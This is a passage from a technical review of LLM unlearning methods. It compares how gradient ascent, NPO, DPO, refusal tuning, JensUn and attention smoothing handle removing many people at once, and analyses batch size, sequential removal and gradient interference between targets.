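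The collapse of gradient ascent fits the formula, and none of the methods trained on a retain set, which might have limited the damage. The failure of NPO is harder to explain from the loss alone. Its gradient shrinks early in training, but that can't fully explain the failure, because NPO was the strongest of the methods that change the weights when people were removed one at a time. The batch runs used lower learning rates, which may have been too low for NPO and DPO.

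*Unlearning That Lasts* partly supports that reading with its ten-person tests on Phi-3 Mini. Raising the learning rate from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered worst-case accuracy on plain questions from 72.5 to 50.4 percent for NPO and from 70.2 to 42.0 percent for DPO. Increasing training from five passes over the data to ten left NPO slightly worse, at 52.7 percent, but improved gradient difference from 22.1 to 9.2 percent. A gradient that has faded for NPO but not for gradient difference would explain this result.

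*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports a similar contrast on RWKU with a Llama 3.2 model. Gradient ascent lowered the forget score on fill-in-the-blank probes from 39.66 to 1.62, but raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, from 12.87 to 976. NPO scored 39.07 when restricted to the same three layers and 35.91 when it updated every weight. The 1.62 is imprecise, with a reported spread of ±17.1, but the rise in perplexity leaves little doubt that the model was broken. These results compare losses and don't show the effect of the number of people.

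Results at several batch sizes are available only for invented people. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed 2, 10 and 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. They scored each method out of 100 for forgetting and for utility, with higher being better for both. Each score is a harmonic mean of several measures, so it falls to zero if any one of them does. The forgetting score includes a measure of variety in the output, so that repetitive nonsense doesn't count as success. All the runs below add ordinary training on a retain set.

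| Method | 2 authors: forgetting / utility | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.1 / 75.8 | 3.2 / 75.9 | 3.2 / 75.9 |
| Gradient difference | 69.5 / 66.6 | 3.9 / 29.3 | 0.0 / 50.3 |
| NPO | 71.1 / 64.1 | 73.3 / 56.6 | 73.0 / 56.6 |
| DPO | 42.9 / 75.7 | 77.2 / 0.0 | 74.3 / 0.0 |
| Refusal tuning | 61.0 / 66.9 | 70.2 / 0.0 | 58.8 / 5.3 |
| Attention smoothing | 82.2 / 76.8 | 77.6 / 73.6 | 78.7 / 73.8 |

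Gradient difference does badly here with only ten authors, even with its retain term. Otherwise, the ranking is almost the reverse of that for celebrities. NPO holds up as the batch grows, and refusal tuning loses nearly all its utility. But with a different retain loss, refusal tuning kept a utility of 74 to 76 at all three sizes and a forgetting score of about 60. It is therefore hard to predict how a method such as refusal tuning will scale without knowing the retain loss, the learning rate and the length of training.

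### Ten people on Phi-3 Mini

The ten-person test in *Unlearning That Lasts* is the most detailed comparison of these losses on one batch of real people. The first two columns below give worst-case forget accuracy in percent, where lower is better. The other four measure general ability, where higher is better. "Knowledge" is a standard multiple-choice exam (MMLU), "reasoning" is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and "win rate" compares replies to everyday requests with the original model's.

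| Method | Blanks | Questions | Knowledge | Reasoning | Fluency | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.0 | 78.6 | 63.4 | 37.6 | 708 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3 | 2.3 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 69 | 0.01 |
| Gradient difference | 22.3 | 22.1 | 61.6 | 7.3 | 612 | 0.42 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 42.0 | 61.9 | 31.6 | 722 | 0.20 |
| NPO | 55.4 | 50.4 | 62.8 | 32.8 | 738 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 54.2 | 42.7 | 62.6 | 38.1 | 717 | 0.47 |
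| Refusal tuning | 89.1 | 74.8 | 63.4 | 40.5 | 670 | 0.48 |
| JensUn | 16.3 | 6.1 | 63.2 | 38.5 | 694 | 0.52 |

Gradient ascent gets the best forget scores but leaves the model unable to write a sentence. The model's MMLU score still falls by only about six points, because MMLU only measures which of the offered options the model gives the highest probability. A study that reported only forgetting and MMLU could make a collapsed model look successful.

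The retain term in gradient difference prevents most of the visible breakdown, and the win rate of 0.42 looks tolerable, but the reasoning score falls from 37.6 to 7.3. The reasoning tasks require the model to write out several steps before it answers, so they may expose damage that doesn't show in short replies. DPO has good fluency and reasoning but a win rate of only 0.20. A sample from the historical-events experiment suggests how this can happen. When asked for a snarky one-sentence summary of *The Shining*, the model trained with DPO replied with just the title.

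JensUn is the only method in the table that removes most of the facts and leaves general ability roughly where it was. The size of its lead depends on the settings. At a higher learning rate, gradient difference also got down to 6.1 percent on questions, and its 5.3 percent on blanks was better than JensUn's 16.3, but that run scored only 4.8 on reasoning. The two losses can therefore reach similar levels of forgetting, but gradient difference does more damage to reasoning in the process. The learning rates also came from a small search on the same probes that supply the final scores, which may make every method that went through it look better than it is.

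### The conflict over refusal tuning

Refusal tuning was the steadiest way to remove up to 50 people from Llama 3, but it removed almost none of a batch of ten from Phi-3 Mini. In the worst case, Phi-3 Mini still answered 74.8 percent of the questions, compared with 78.6 percent before training.

Refusal tuning looks ineffective on Phi-3 Mini by either worst-case accuracy or ROUGE-L, so stricter scoring probably doesn't fully explain why it did worse there than on Llama. The Llama result uses ROUGE-L on single questions, while the Phi-3 result is a worst-case accuracy. *Unlearning That Lasts* also scored refusal tuning on Phi-3 Mini with ROUGE-L and got 48.5 on blanks and 46.3 on questions. Those scores are close to the averages of 47.1 and 47.4 that Jin and colleagues report for the untouched model, over a larger set of people.

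Llama 3 and Phi-3 Mini already responded differently to refusal tuning when only one person was targeted, so batch size doesn't explain the difference either. In the single-target runs by Jin and colleagues, refusal tuning lowered the overall forget score from 79.6 to 33.1 for Llama 3, but only from 51.8 to 51.7 for Phi-3 Mini.

The remaining possible explanations are the model and the training settings. *Unlearning That Lasts* used the default learning rate for refusal tuning, $5\times10^{-7}$, without adjusting it for the batch, and ran NPO and DPO at a rate 20 times higher. Refusal tuning might have done better with a tuned rate. However, Jin and colleagues searched for a suitable rate for each method, up to $10^{-5}$, and still report no effect on Phi-3 Mini, so the learning rate is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one. The choice of model is currently the best-supported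 explanation, but it is unclear why refusal tuning would not work on Phi-3 Mini. Phi-3 Mini also responded less than Llama 3 to a prompt telling it to act as if it had forgotten the person, which Jin and colleagues attribute to differences in how well models follow instructions. That reason may not apply to refusal tuning, which changes the weights.

Even refusal tuning's favourable result on Llama 3 calls for caution. With a single target, it left most of the fill-in-the-blank knowledge in place and lowered fluency from 705.8 to 588.1, more than any other method in that test. It may hold steady in batches partly because it teaches the model to refuse, which requires far less change than removing what the model knows about fifty people.

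### Smoothing attention

Zare Zade and colleagues try to give the model a more natural target than a stock refusal. Their method works on *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier words in a text as it processes each new one. It divides the attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ greater than 1:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V;\tau)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

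The matrices $Q$ and $K$ determine how relevant each earlier word is, $V$ holds the information the words pass on, and $d_k$ is a fixed scaling number. A higher temperature $\tau$ spreads the weights more evenly. If two earlier words have scaled scores of 4 and 0, the first gets 98 percent of the weight at $\tau=1$ and 88 percent at $\tau=2$.

On text about the TOFU authors, smoothing the attention made names, dates and other factual words much harder for the model to predict, but affected words such as "is" and "the" less. The smoothed model can therefore serve as a teacher that writes coherently but is vague about facts. A second copy of the model, with normal attention, learns to match the teacher's predictions on the forget set by minimising the KL divergence between them. The gradient for each logit is the copy's probability minus the teacher's, so it reaches zero when the two agree.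 This method mostly preserves the probabilities of function words, which gradient ascent lowers along with those of factual words.

To test on real people, Zare Zade and colleagues chose a small group whom the model knew well and used the model's own answers about them as the forget set. They used comparable people as neighbours, some for the retain loss and the rest for testing. The scores below mean the same as in the TOFU test, except that utility is now measured on the neighbours. The last column is the average score on four general tests.

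| Method | Forgetting | Neighbour utility | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.8 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| Gradient difference | 65.7 | 21.8 | 44.2 |
| NPO | 71.4 | 21.4 | 48.8 |
| DPO | 82.5 | 0.0 | 54.4 |
| Refusal tuning | 78.4 | 0.0 | 55.5 |
| Refusal tuning, other retain loss | 78.0 | 52.8 | 53.9 |
| Attention smoothing, ordinary retain training | 77.0 | 54.1 | 51.2 |
| Attention smoothing, KL retain loss | 79.6 | 55.8 | 54.2 |

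The DPO and refusal-tuned models do nearly as well as the original on the general tests, so their zeros do not mean collapse. The refusal-tuned model most likely scores zero because it also refuses questions about the neighbours. NPO hardly changed Llama 3 in the RWKU batches, but here it makes the model forget a good deal and does heavy damage, another sign that its effect depends on how hard the model is trained.

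Attention smoothing with the KL retain loss has the best balance of forgetting and utility, but Zare Zade and colleagues overstate the result when they say it beats every baseline on both, because DPO forgets more. Attention smoothing leads the better version of refusal tuning by 1.6 points on forgetting and 3.0 on neighbours. It also loses more ability in school mathematics, where its score fell from 75.5 to 68.8, while refusal tuning's fell only to 73.2. The comparison covers a single small cohort of real people, and the only evidence on how attention smoothing performs as the batch grows comes from tests on the invented authors.

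## Whether a batch is harder than one removal at a time

Jin and colleagues conclude that removing a batch is "significantly more challenging" than removing one person and can make the model collapse. Their evidence comes from two experiments on Llama 3. NPO removed most of the knowledge about a person when people were removed one at a time, but left most of it in place when 10 to 50 people were removed together. However, the batch runs also used a third fewer passes over the data and lower learning rates, so they would probably leave more knowledge behind even if the number of people made no difference.

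### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Let $f_i(S)$ be the share of questions about person $i$ that a model still answers after the removal of everyone in the set $S$. The extra difficulty of a batch $B$ is then

$$\Delta(B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[f_i(B)-f_i(\{i\})\big].$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that removing people in a batch leaves more knowledge of them in the model than removing the same people separately would. The comparison has to use the same people in both conditions, because some are harder to remove than others. The score also has to be an average per person, because the chance of removing everyone on a list falls as the list gets longer, even if batching doesn't make anyone harder to remove.

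The amount of training is harder to equalise. If each person has $n$ examples, each update uses $b$ examples, and training makes $E$ passes over the data, the number of updates for $N$ people is $U = EnN/b$. When $N$ changes, at least one of $U$, $E$, $n$ and $b$ must also change.

| Kept the same | What changes from 10 people to 50 |
|---|---|
| Passes, and examples per update | Five times as many updates |
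| Updates, and examples per update | A fifth as many passes |
| Passes and updates | Five times as many examples in each update |

In every row, going from ten people to fifty cuts one person's average share of an update from a tenth to a fiftieth. The rows differ in how far the weights can move. With an optimiser such as AdamW, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so $U$ updates at rate $\eta$ can move it by about $\eta U$. The weights can move as far for fifty people as for ten if the number of updates is fixed, and five times as far if the number of passes is fixed, which allows more forgetting but also more damage.

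More training can improve forgetting even when the number of targets stays the same. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model unlearn 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels. When they expanded the forget set from 100 examples to 236 and still trained for five passes, the effectiveness score rose from 0.799 to 0.871 for gradient ascent and from 0.794 to 0.893 for NPO, where 1 is complete success. Both methods also changed slightly more of the model's answers about nearby facts.

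Using a fixed learning rate doesn't show whether a batch is harder either, because a rate that suits one person may not suit ten. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that some of the settings tuned for RWKU carried over poorly to its ten-person batches, and ran a new search. Searching equally for good settings at every batch size is fairer than using one rate for all. Retain data also matters, because if only the larger batch gets retain text, the effect of that text can't be separated from the effect of size.

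The best design is probably to train each run until it reaches the same level of forgetting, then compare the damage. Removing a batch is "harder" if it does more damage for the same amount of forgetting.

### One person and ten people on Phi-3 Mini

Two sets of published results allow a rough comparison. Jin and colleagues removed people from Phi-3 Mini one at a time, while *Unlearning That Lasts* removed ten at once from the same model, with learning rates chosen for the batch. Both report ROUGE-L scores on the forget probes, where lower is better. The last two columns of the table below show how much of the original score on neighbour probes remained.

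| Method | People per model | Blanks | Questions | Neighbour blanks kept | Neighbour questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 90% | 87% |
| NPO | 10 | 22.5 | 22.3 | 65% | 63% |
| DPO | 1 | 25.0 | 19.1 | 74% | 64% |
| DPO | 10 | 22.5 | 19.6 | 57% | 40% |

Removing ten people at once produced nearly as much forgetting as removing one at a time. Only NPO's score on questions was clearly worse for the batch. Batch size alone therefore probably doesn't explain why NPO and DPO failed on ten people in the Llama 3 experiment. The lower learning rates, or the model, may have mattered more there.

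However, the batch did more damage than the single-target runs. NPO lost about three times as large a share of its neighbour scores with ten people as with one, and DPO lost a little over one and a half times as much. Reasoning scores did not fall in the single-target runs, but in the batch NPO lost 13 percent of its original score and DPO lost 16 percent.

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. The single-target scores are averages over many people, while the batch involved only ten. The batch also had five passes over its data. For the neighbour probes, the single-target scores come from ROUGE-L and the batch scores from a judge model, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, forgetting is about equal in the two cases, and the choice of scorer is unlikely to explain the drop in reasoning, because both papers measure reasoning with the same tasks.

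### JensUn from ten people to twenty

*Unlearning That Lasts* has the cleanest test of how the number of real people removed at once affects the results. It runs JensUn a second time with 20 RWKU people instead of 10 and keeps every other setting the same. Forget scores are worst-case accuracies in percent, and neighbour scores are average accuracies.

| Measure | Original (10 people) | JensUn (10 people) | Original (20 people) | JensUn (20 people) |
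|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks | 91.0 | 16.3 | 92.4 | 20.4 |
| Questions | 78.6 | 6.1 | 82.5 | 16.9 |
| Neighbour blanks | 59.6 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 39.2 |
| Neighbour questions | 60.8 | 42.4 | 65.6 | 52.4 |
| Fluency | 708 | 694 | 708 | 680 |
| Win rate | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Worst-case accuracy rose from 16.3 to 20.4 percent on blanks and from 6.1 to 16.9 percent on questions, while general ability held steady. Less training does not explain the rise, because the model trained on each person's text for the same number of passes as before and received about twice as many updates overall.

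The 4.1-point rise on blanks could be chance. RWKU has about 16 blanks and 14 questions per person, so if each probe were an independent draw, the difference between the two runs would have a standard error of nearly 4 points on blanks and about 3 on questions. The 10.8-point rise on questions looks real, although there was only one run at each size.

It is less clear that the larger batch caused this. The untouched model also scored higher on questions about the larger group, at 82.5 percent against 78.6. If the 20 people include the original 10 and everyone has the same number of questions, the untouched model answered 86.4 percent of the questions about the ten newcomers. JensUn's result would then also fit a case in which the first ten stayed at 6.1 percent and the newcomers ended at 27.7, because the newcomers were harder to remove and the batch size made no difference. A third run that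 removed only the ten newcomers would distinguish between the two explanations.

On questions, the model kept 80 percent of its original neighbour score with 20 people, compared with 70 percent with 10, which is not what one would expect if the task had become harder in every way. The model both forgot less and did less damage with 20, which may mean only that the same settings act more gently on a larger group. When *Unlearning That Lasts* doubled the number of passes for ten people, most methods made the model forget more and lose a little more of what it should have kept. Longer training might do the same for twenty, and the neighbour scores would then show whether the extra forgetting caused more damage.

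### Ten updates for 2, 20 and 100 people

WPU covers a much wider range of sizes than the JensUn test, but its training settings change with the number of people. The settings that Liu, Zhang and colleagues list work out as follows for methods that train directly on the Wikipedia pages, counting each person's one page as one example.

| | 2 people | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over each page | 10 | 10 | 2 |
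| Pages per update | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Updates in total | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One person's total weight | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Training takes 10 updates however many people are removed, since that is always the number of passes times people, divided by pages per update. With 2 people, each person makes up half of every update, for a total weight of $10\times\tfrac12=5$. With 20 people, each makes up a twentieth of every update, for a total of 0.5. With 100, each makes up a twentieth of only two updates, for a total of 0.1. A person in the largest batch therefore has a fiftieth of the influence on training that a person in the smallest has. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried three learning rates at each size and kept the best, but the highest was only three times the lowest.

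This design lets the weights change by about the same amount at every batch size. It can be read as a test of how many people can be removed in ten updates, which is a reasonable question if computing time is the main constraint. But it is a poor test of whether removing someone becomes harder when others are removed at the same time.

The charts show much the same pattern at all three sizes. Gradient ascent makes the model forget the targets, but the model often produces gibberish. Methods that use an instruction to refuse protect the targets well, but the model also refuses unrelated questions. The WPU team's own method, which trains the model on predictions made with other people's names, has the best all-round results.

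The charts can't show whether removing 100 people is harder than removing 2, because each score is a percentage of the best method's score at that size. If every method did half as well with 100 people, the charts would look the same. The raw forgetting scores that Liu, Zhang and colleagues print, which range from 75.9 to 88.3 out of 100, are for removing two people. Each is an average over five pairs, so it covers at most ten people and around 50 questions.

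Raw scores for the largest batch would be useful mainly if they showed good forgetting, because the batch would then have succeeded with far less training per person. Poor forgetting of 100 people could come from the two passes, from each person's small share of each update, or from removing the other 99 people at the same time.

### Fifty, 100 and 200 facts

The clearest decline with size comes from the Harry Potter study, which removed facts rather than people. Wang and colleagues tried to stop the model from inferring each fact as well as recalling it. A model that no longer states that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still work it out if it knows that Arthur is the father of both. The forget set therefore contains each target fact and a selection of the facts that support it. The effectiveness score is an average over chains of supporting facts. A chain scores 1 if the model gets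 any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in the model's confidence in the weakest fact on the chain.

| Target facts | Average of five methods | Gradient ascent | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.926 | 0.905 |
| 200 | 0.729 | 0.841 | 0.485 |

Wang and colleagues caution that the added facts may be part of the reason. They ranked the facts by how many supporting chains each one had, and took the top 50, 100 and 200. Their search may have found a smaller share of the chains for lower-ranked facts. Any chains the search missed are left out of the forget set but still count in the score.

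The difference between methods suggests that poor coverage is not the whole explanation. All five methods used the same search results, so poor coverage should have held all of them back, yet with 200 facts gradient ascent still scored 0.841 while SimNPO fell to 0.485. If SimNPO had still scored 0.905 on the first 100 facts, its average on the second 100 would have to be about 0.07. The same calculation gives 0.76 for gradient ascent. It seems more likely that SimNPO also became less effective on the facts it had handled well before. However, the score counts any wrong answer as a broken chain, so gradient ascent may do better partly because it damages knowledge outside its forget set, including the chains that the search missed.

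The result may not carry over to batches of people. Two hundred facts would describe only ten people at TOFU's rate of 20 facts each, and these facts all come from one closely connected fictional world. The score also measures whether the model could infer a fact, while the scores for RWKU and WPU measure whether it gives the answer. But the model has 27 billion parameters, several times as many as the models in the tests on people, so using a larger model does not seem to prevent the decline.

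### One batch or several rounds

Single-target removal produces a separate model for each person, so a provider's practical alternative to a batch is to remove people from the same model one after another or a few at a time.

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, compared removal in a single batch with removal in a sequence of requests, using TOFU's invented authors, four to a request. They describe two ways a sequence can do more harm than its separate steps would suggest. First, the model loses some general ability with each removal, and the losses add up. Second, in what they call *cascading degradation*, earlier removals partly erase the authors in later requests, so a full course of training on those requests changes the model more than necessary.

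The researchers found that the model already gave much lower probabilities to the correct answers about later authors before it was trained to forget them. Later requests also did more damage. For the small model Phi-1.5, trained with NPO and a retain loss, the utility score started at 0.524 and fell to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and 0.184 after the five requests. The first request lowered the score by 0.041 and the fifth by 0.125, although the learning rate halved after every request and the forget scores changed little. If each request had lowered the score only as much as the first, it would have ended at about 0.32.

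Gradient ascent pushes harder as the model forgets, which helps explain this pattern. An author the model has half forgotten gets a stronger push from the first update than an untouched author would. NPO can have a similar problem if the current model becomes the new reference for each request, because the ratio that weakens the push then restarts at 1. If the original model remained the reference, the push would start out weaker for an author the model had already partly forgotten.

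Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove a simple case, for gradient ascent on a logistic regression model with two sets of $n$ examples. Each example in one set resembles its counterpart in the other and has the same label. Let $\Delta\theta_{\text{seq}}$ be the change in the weights when the model unlearns the second set after the first, and $\Delta\theta_{\text{ind}}$ the change when it unlearns the second set from its original state. Then

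$$\|\Delta\theta_{\text{seq}}\| > \|\Delta\theta_{\text{ind}}\| + TC\sqrt{n},$$

where $T$ is the number of updates, $C$ is a positive constant that depends on the data, and the norm measures how far the change in the weights shifts the model's outputs on the data. The gap grows with longer training. The theorem compares a later step with a fresh start, though, and doesn't cover a joint batch.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared removing authors in sequence with removing all the authors requested so far in one run, and tuned the learning rates so that both methods achieved about the same level of forgetting. Utility fell only mildly as the batch grew from 4 authors to 20, but it fell steeply in the sequence. Because forgetting is matched, this comes closest to a fair comparison of all the tests of size. The batch clearly did better, and the results suggest that a larger batch need not do much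 more damage. However, the authors removed were invented, which makes them easier to remove than real people.

The size of the gap also depends on the requests and the method. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between news articles and Harry Potter text, the model's ability fell less between requests than with consecutive Harry Potter books. Removing unrelated people in sequence might therefore reduce ability less than removing TOFU authors, whose data all have the same format. With their own method, which limits how far each request changes the weights that earlier ones relied on, Phi-1.5 still had a utility score of 0.453 after five requests.

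When Belieni and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove real people sequentially, a model with 3 billion parameters had lost nearly all its utility after 16 people. When Jin and colleagues used it to remove real people in batches, a model with 8 billion parameters began to collapse at 30. This agrees with the result on invented authors, but the two tests also differ in training data and learning rate as well as model size, so comparing them is only weak evidence about which approach is safer.

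Requests arrive over time, so a provider that prefers batches would have to restart from the original model each round and remove everyone who has asked so far. Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider this unrealistic because in their setting the data from earlier requests are no longer available. The objection is weaker for famous people, since the provider could keep a list of names and use the original model to generate the forget set again. However, the provider would then have to keep that model, which still contains the information about them.

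Repeated batches take considerably more computing than sequential removal, but the amount may be manageable. With $m$ new people in each of $R$ rounds, sequential removal trains on $mR$ people in total, and repeated batches train on $mR(R+1)/2$. For ten new people a month over a year, the totals are 120 and 780. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports that a ten-person run on Phi-3 Mini takes 45 to 60 minutes on a few A100 graphics processors. If the time grows in proportion to the number of people, the repeated batches would need roughly 60 to 80 hours over the year. The last run would have to remove 120 people at once, more than the largest batch in WPU.

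## How the removed people affect one another

All the removals in a batch change the same weights, so a training step meant to remove one person also changes the information the model stores about the others. A short calculation gives the size and direction of this side effect.

### One step on one person

Let $L_j(\theta)$ be the model's loss on text about person $j$, meaning minus the log-probability it gives that text. Forgetting person $j$ means raising $L_j$. The gradient $g_j=\nabla L_j(\theta)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises this loss fastest. A step of gradient ascent on person $i$, with step size $\eta$, moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta g_i$. If the step is small, the loss on person $j$ changes by

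$$L_j(\theta+\eta g_i)-L_j(\theta)\;\approx\;\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j=\eta\,\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|\cos\phi_{ij},$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose Stephen King and Jack Nicholson are both on the list of people to remove. If their gradients are aligned, their dot product is positive, and a step against King also removes some of the model's knowledge of Nicholson, which is helpful interference. If their gradients are opposed, the dot product is negative, and the step against King makes text about Nicholson more likely, which is harmful interference. If Nicholson is supposed to stay, the labels swap, so aligned gradients cause harmful interference.

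Opposed gradients could easily arise from the way a model computes probabilities. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so when training lowers the probability of one answer, the combined probability of the others must rise. A model that becomes less likely to name King as the author of a horror novel may become more likely to name another horror writer, who could also be on the list.

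For a batch of $N$ people with averaged gradients, the change for person $j$ is

$$\Delta L_j\;\approx\;\frac{\eta}{N}\Big(\|g_j\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j} g_i\cdot g_j\Big).$$

The average of $\Delta L_j$ over the batch is $\eta$ times the squared length of the mean gradient, so it can't be negative. One person's loss can still fall if the other gradients oppose theirs strongly enough. But in a large batch, pairs of gradients can't strongly oppose each other on average. If the gradients all have the same length, the average cosine between pairs is at least $-1/(N-1)$, which is about −0.11 for ten people and −0.02 for fifty. Strong harmful interference would therefore affect particular pairs of people, and an average over the batch could hide it.

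### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose the gradients of the targets and of one person the model should keep all have length 1, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.1. These values are chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from a real model. In a batch of $N$ targets, each target's loss then rises by $0.1+0.9/N$ times the step size, while the kept person's loss rises by 0.1 times the step size regardless of $N$.

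| Targets | Rise in each target's loss | Rise in the kept person's loss | Kept person's rise if the step is enlarged until each target's is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.118 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

With fifty targets, a person's own gradient contributes 0.02 of the 0.118 rise in their loss, and the other 49 people's gradients contribute the remaining 0.098, or 83 percent. The targets' losses rise together because their gradients share a direction, which the kept person's gradient also shares. Raising each target's loss by 1.0 takes a step about 8.5 times as large as for a single target, and that step raises the kept person's loss nearly as much as the targets'.

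If all the cosines were zero, each of the fifty targets would rise by only 0.02, but the kept person would not be affected. A provider could then make the step fifty times larger without affecting that person, to first order. Shared directions therefore make forgetting a batch faster but less selective. This agrees with the rough comparison on Phi-3 Mini, where removing ten people at once gave about as much forgetting as removing one but did more damage to neighbours.

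### Where the approximation breaks down

The formula describes one small step, but training takes dozens or hundreds, and the gradients change along the way. With gradient ascent, they grow as forgetting proceeds, so products measured before training will probably understate the later effects. With NPO, they shrink, so a person the model forgets early soon stops affecting the rest.

AdamW also rescales the update separately for each weight, so the relevant product is closer to $g_i^{\top}Dg_j$, where $D$ holds the scaling factors. This product can differ from $g_i\cdot g_j$ in both size and sign. A retain loss adds another term to the update, which may cancel part of the damage to people the model should keep.

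For a method other than gradient ascent, $g_i$ has to be replaced with the direction in which that method moves the weights. With refusal tuning, the steps for different people are probably well aligned, since the model is trained to give much the same reply about everyone. That would help with removing the batch but could also teach the model to refuse questions about people outside it.

The loss can also change without changing the model's answer. If the probability of "Portland" as King's birthplace drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by about 0.4, but the model will still usually answer "Portland".

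### Paris, Madrid and Mozart

Real cosines can be far higher than 0.1. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) report a cosine of 0.84 between the weight updates for "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Spain is Madrid" in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They describe this as unlearning the Paris fact weakening the Madrid fact 84 percent as strongly as the Paris fact itself. *RepSelect*, a later paper by the same two researchers and a third, repeats the comparison and specifies that it involves no unlearning run, so the 84 percent is a prediction about a first small step and does not measure how often the model would get Madrid wrong afterwards.

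Sondej and Yang attribute the overlap to the many ways a model can become less likely to follow "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It can lose the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Most of the internal activity behind the sentence is general, like the last two, and the equivalent sentence about Spain relies on it too.

More distant facts overlapped much less. The overlap was around 10 percent for sentences about the chemical elements in salt or diamond. For the two people in the test, it was 10 to 12 percent for sentences stating that Napoleon was French and 4 to 6 percent for sentences stating that Mozart was Austrian.

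Wording seems to matter as much as meaning. A fact about Paris stated in English overlapped with the same fact by 54 percent in German and 48 percent in Spanish, but by only 16 percent in Russian and 4 percent in Portuguese. By this measure, an update against the English sentence affects facts about Madrid far more than it affects the Portuguese statement of the fact it was meant to remove.

This suggests that the cosines within a batch of people depend heavily on how the forget set is written. If the questions about fifty people all follow one template, their gradients could align closely even if the people have nothing else in common, while fifty varied biographies might overlap less. At a cosine of 0.84 between all pairs, the illustration above would lose nearly all its selectivity with ten targets, since each target would rise by 0.856 and the kept person by 0.84.

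### Email addresses that nobody asked to remove

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested whether such overlaps predict what a model forgets. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on news articles and publicly released emails from the energy company Enron. They then asked it for people's personal details, such as email addresses, always in the same question format. They put only some of these details in the forget set and used the rest to measure how far the forgetting spread.

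Unlearning spread almost completely from the listed details to the unlisted ones. The model could answer 14.5 percent of the questions before unlearning. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the details, it answered 0.49 percent of the questions about listed details and 0.43 percent of those about unlisted ones. NPO gave 0.49 percent for both. Even when the forget set contained only 5 percent of the details, both rates fell below 1 percent, and they continued to move together as the forget set grew to 50 percent.

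Chen and colleagues welcome the loss of unlisted details because they assume that a provider wants to remove all private data but can find only part of it. In a batch removal, the model should normally keep information about people who are not on the list, so losing it would mean that the method could not separate them from the people who are. The study's retain set does not show how serious this problem would be, because it consists of news questions and contains no personal details in the same format.

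The fixed question format may explain much of the spread, because a model could pass the test by no longer giving any address in reply to that kind of question. The retraining results fit this explanation. After gradient ascent on a fifth of the details, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, and it then answered 54.3 percent of the listed questions and 54.7 percent of the unlisted ones. A model that had never been trained on the emails reached only 13.1 percent after fine-tuning on the same number of examples, so most of the details must still have been in the unlearned model.

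Chen and colleagues wanted to find out which unlisted details the model forgot most. They measured how far each detail's log-probability had fallen, then correlated the drop with three kinds of link between the detail and the forget set.

| Link to the forget set | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Product of gradients, gradient ascent | 0.73 |
| Product of gradients, NPO | 0.55 |
| Similarity of hidden states, best layer | 0.36 |
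| Closeness in the network of who emailed whom | −0.05 |

The gradient product is the quantity in the first-order formula, so the first row is a fairly direct test of that formula over a whole training run. The correlation of 0.73 accounts for about half of the variation between details. The weaker result for NPO is unsurprising because NPO rescales each text's gradient during training. Both correlations may come partly from the length of a detail's gradient instead of its direction, since a detail with a long gradient is sensitive to almost any change in the weights.

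In a further experiment that went beyond correlation, Chen and colleagues used as the forget set only the 10 percent of details whose gradients had the largest product with the average gradient. After retraining, the model answered 32.2 percent of the questions, compared with 31 to 32 percent after gradient ascent on a random half of the details. The selected tenth thus caused about as much forgetting as a random half, as one would expect if forgetting spreads along shared gradients.

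The finding on social ties is harder to apply to celebrities. Two colleagues who write to each other every day have no fact in common that would help a model recall either one's address. Chen and colleagues similarly describe personal details as isolated, unlike general knowledge. But King and Nicholson are linked by *The Shining*, and a model may well use what it knows about one to answer questions about the other. The result shows that a relationship between two people does not by itself make a model forget both when only one is removed, but it doesn't rule out this effect where the model has learned facts that involve both.

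Chen and colleagues repeated the test with birth dates and birthplaces of TOFU's invented authors, who have no recorded ties. After gradient ascent on a fifth of these, the model again went from answering 42 percent of both listed and unlisted questions to answering none. After retraining, however, it answered 26.2 percent of the listed questions and 8.8 percent of the unlisted ones, so the close agreement between the two groups on the Enron data does not always hold.

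### Superposition and its measurement

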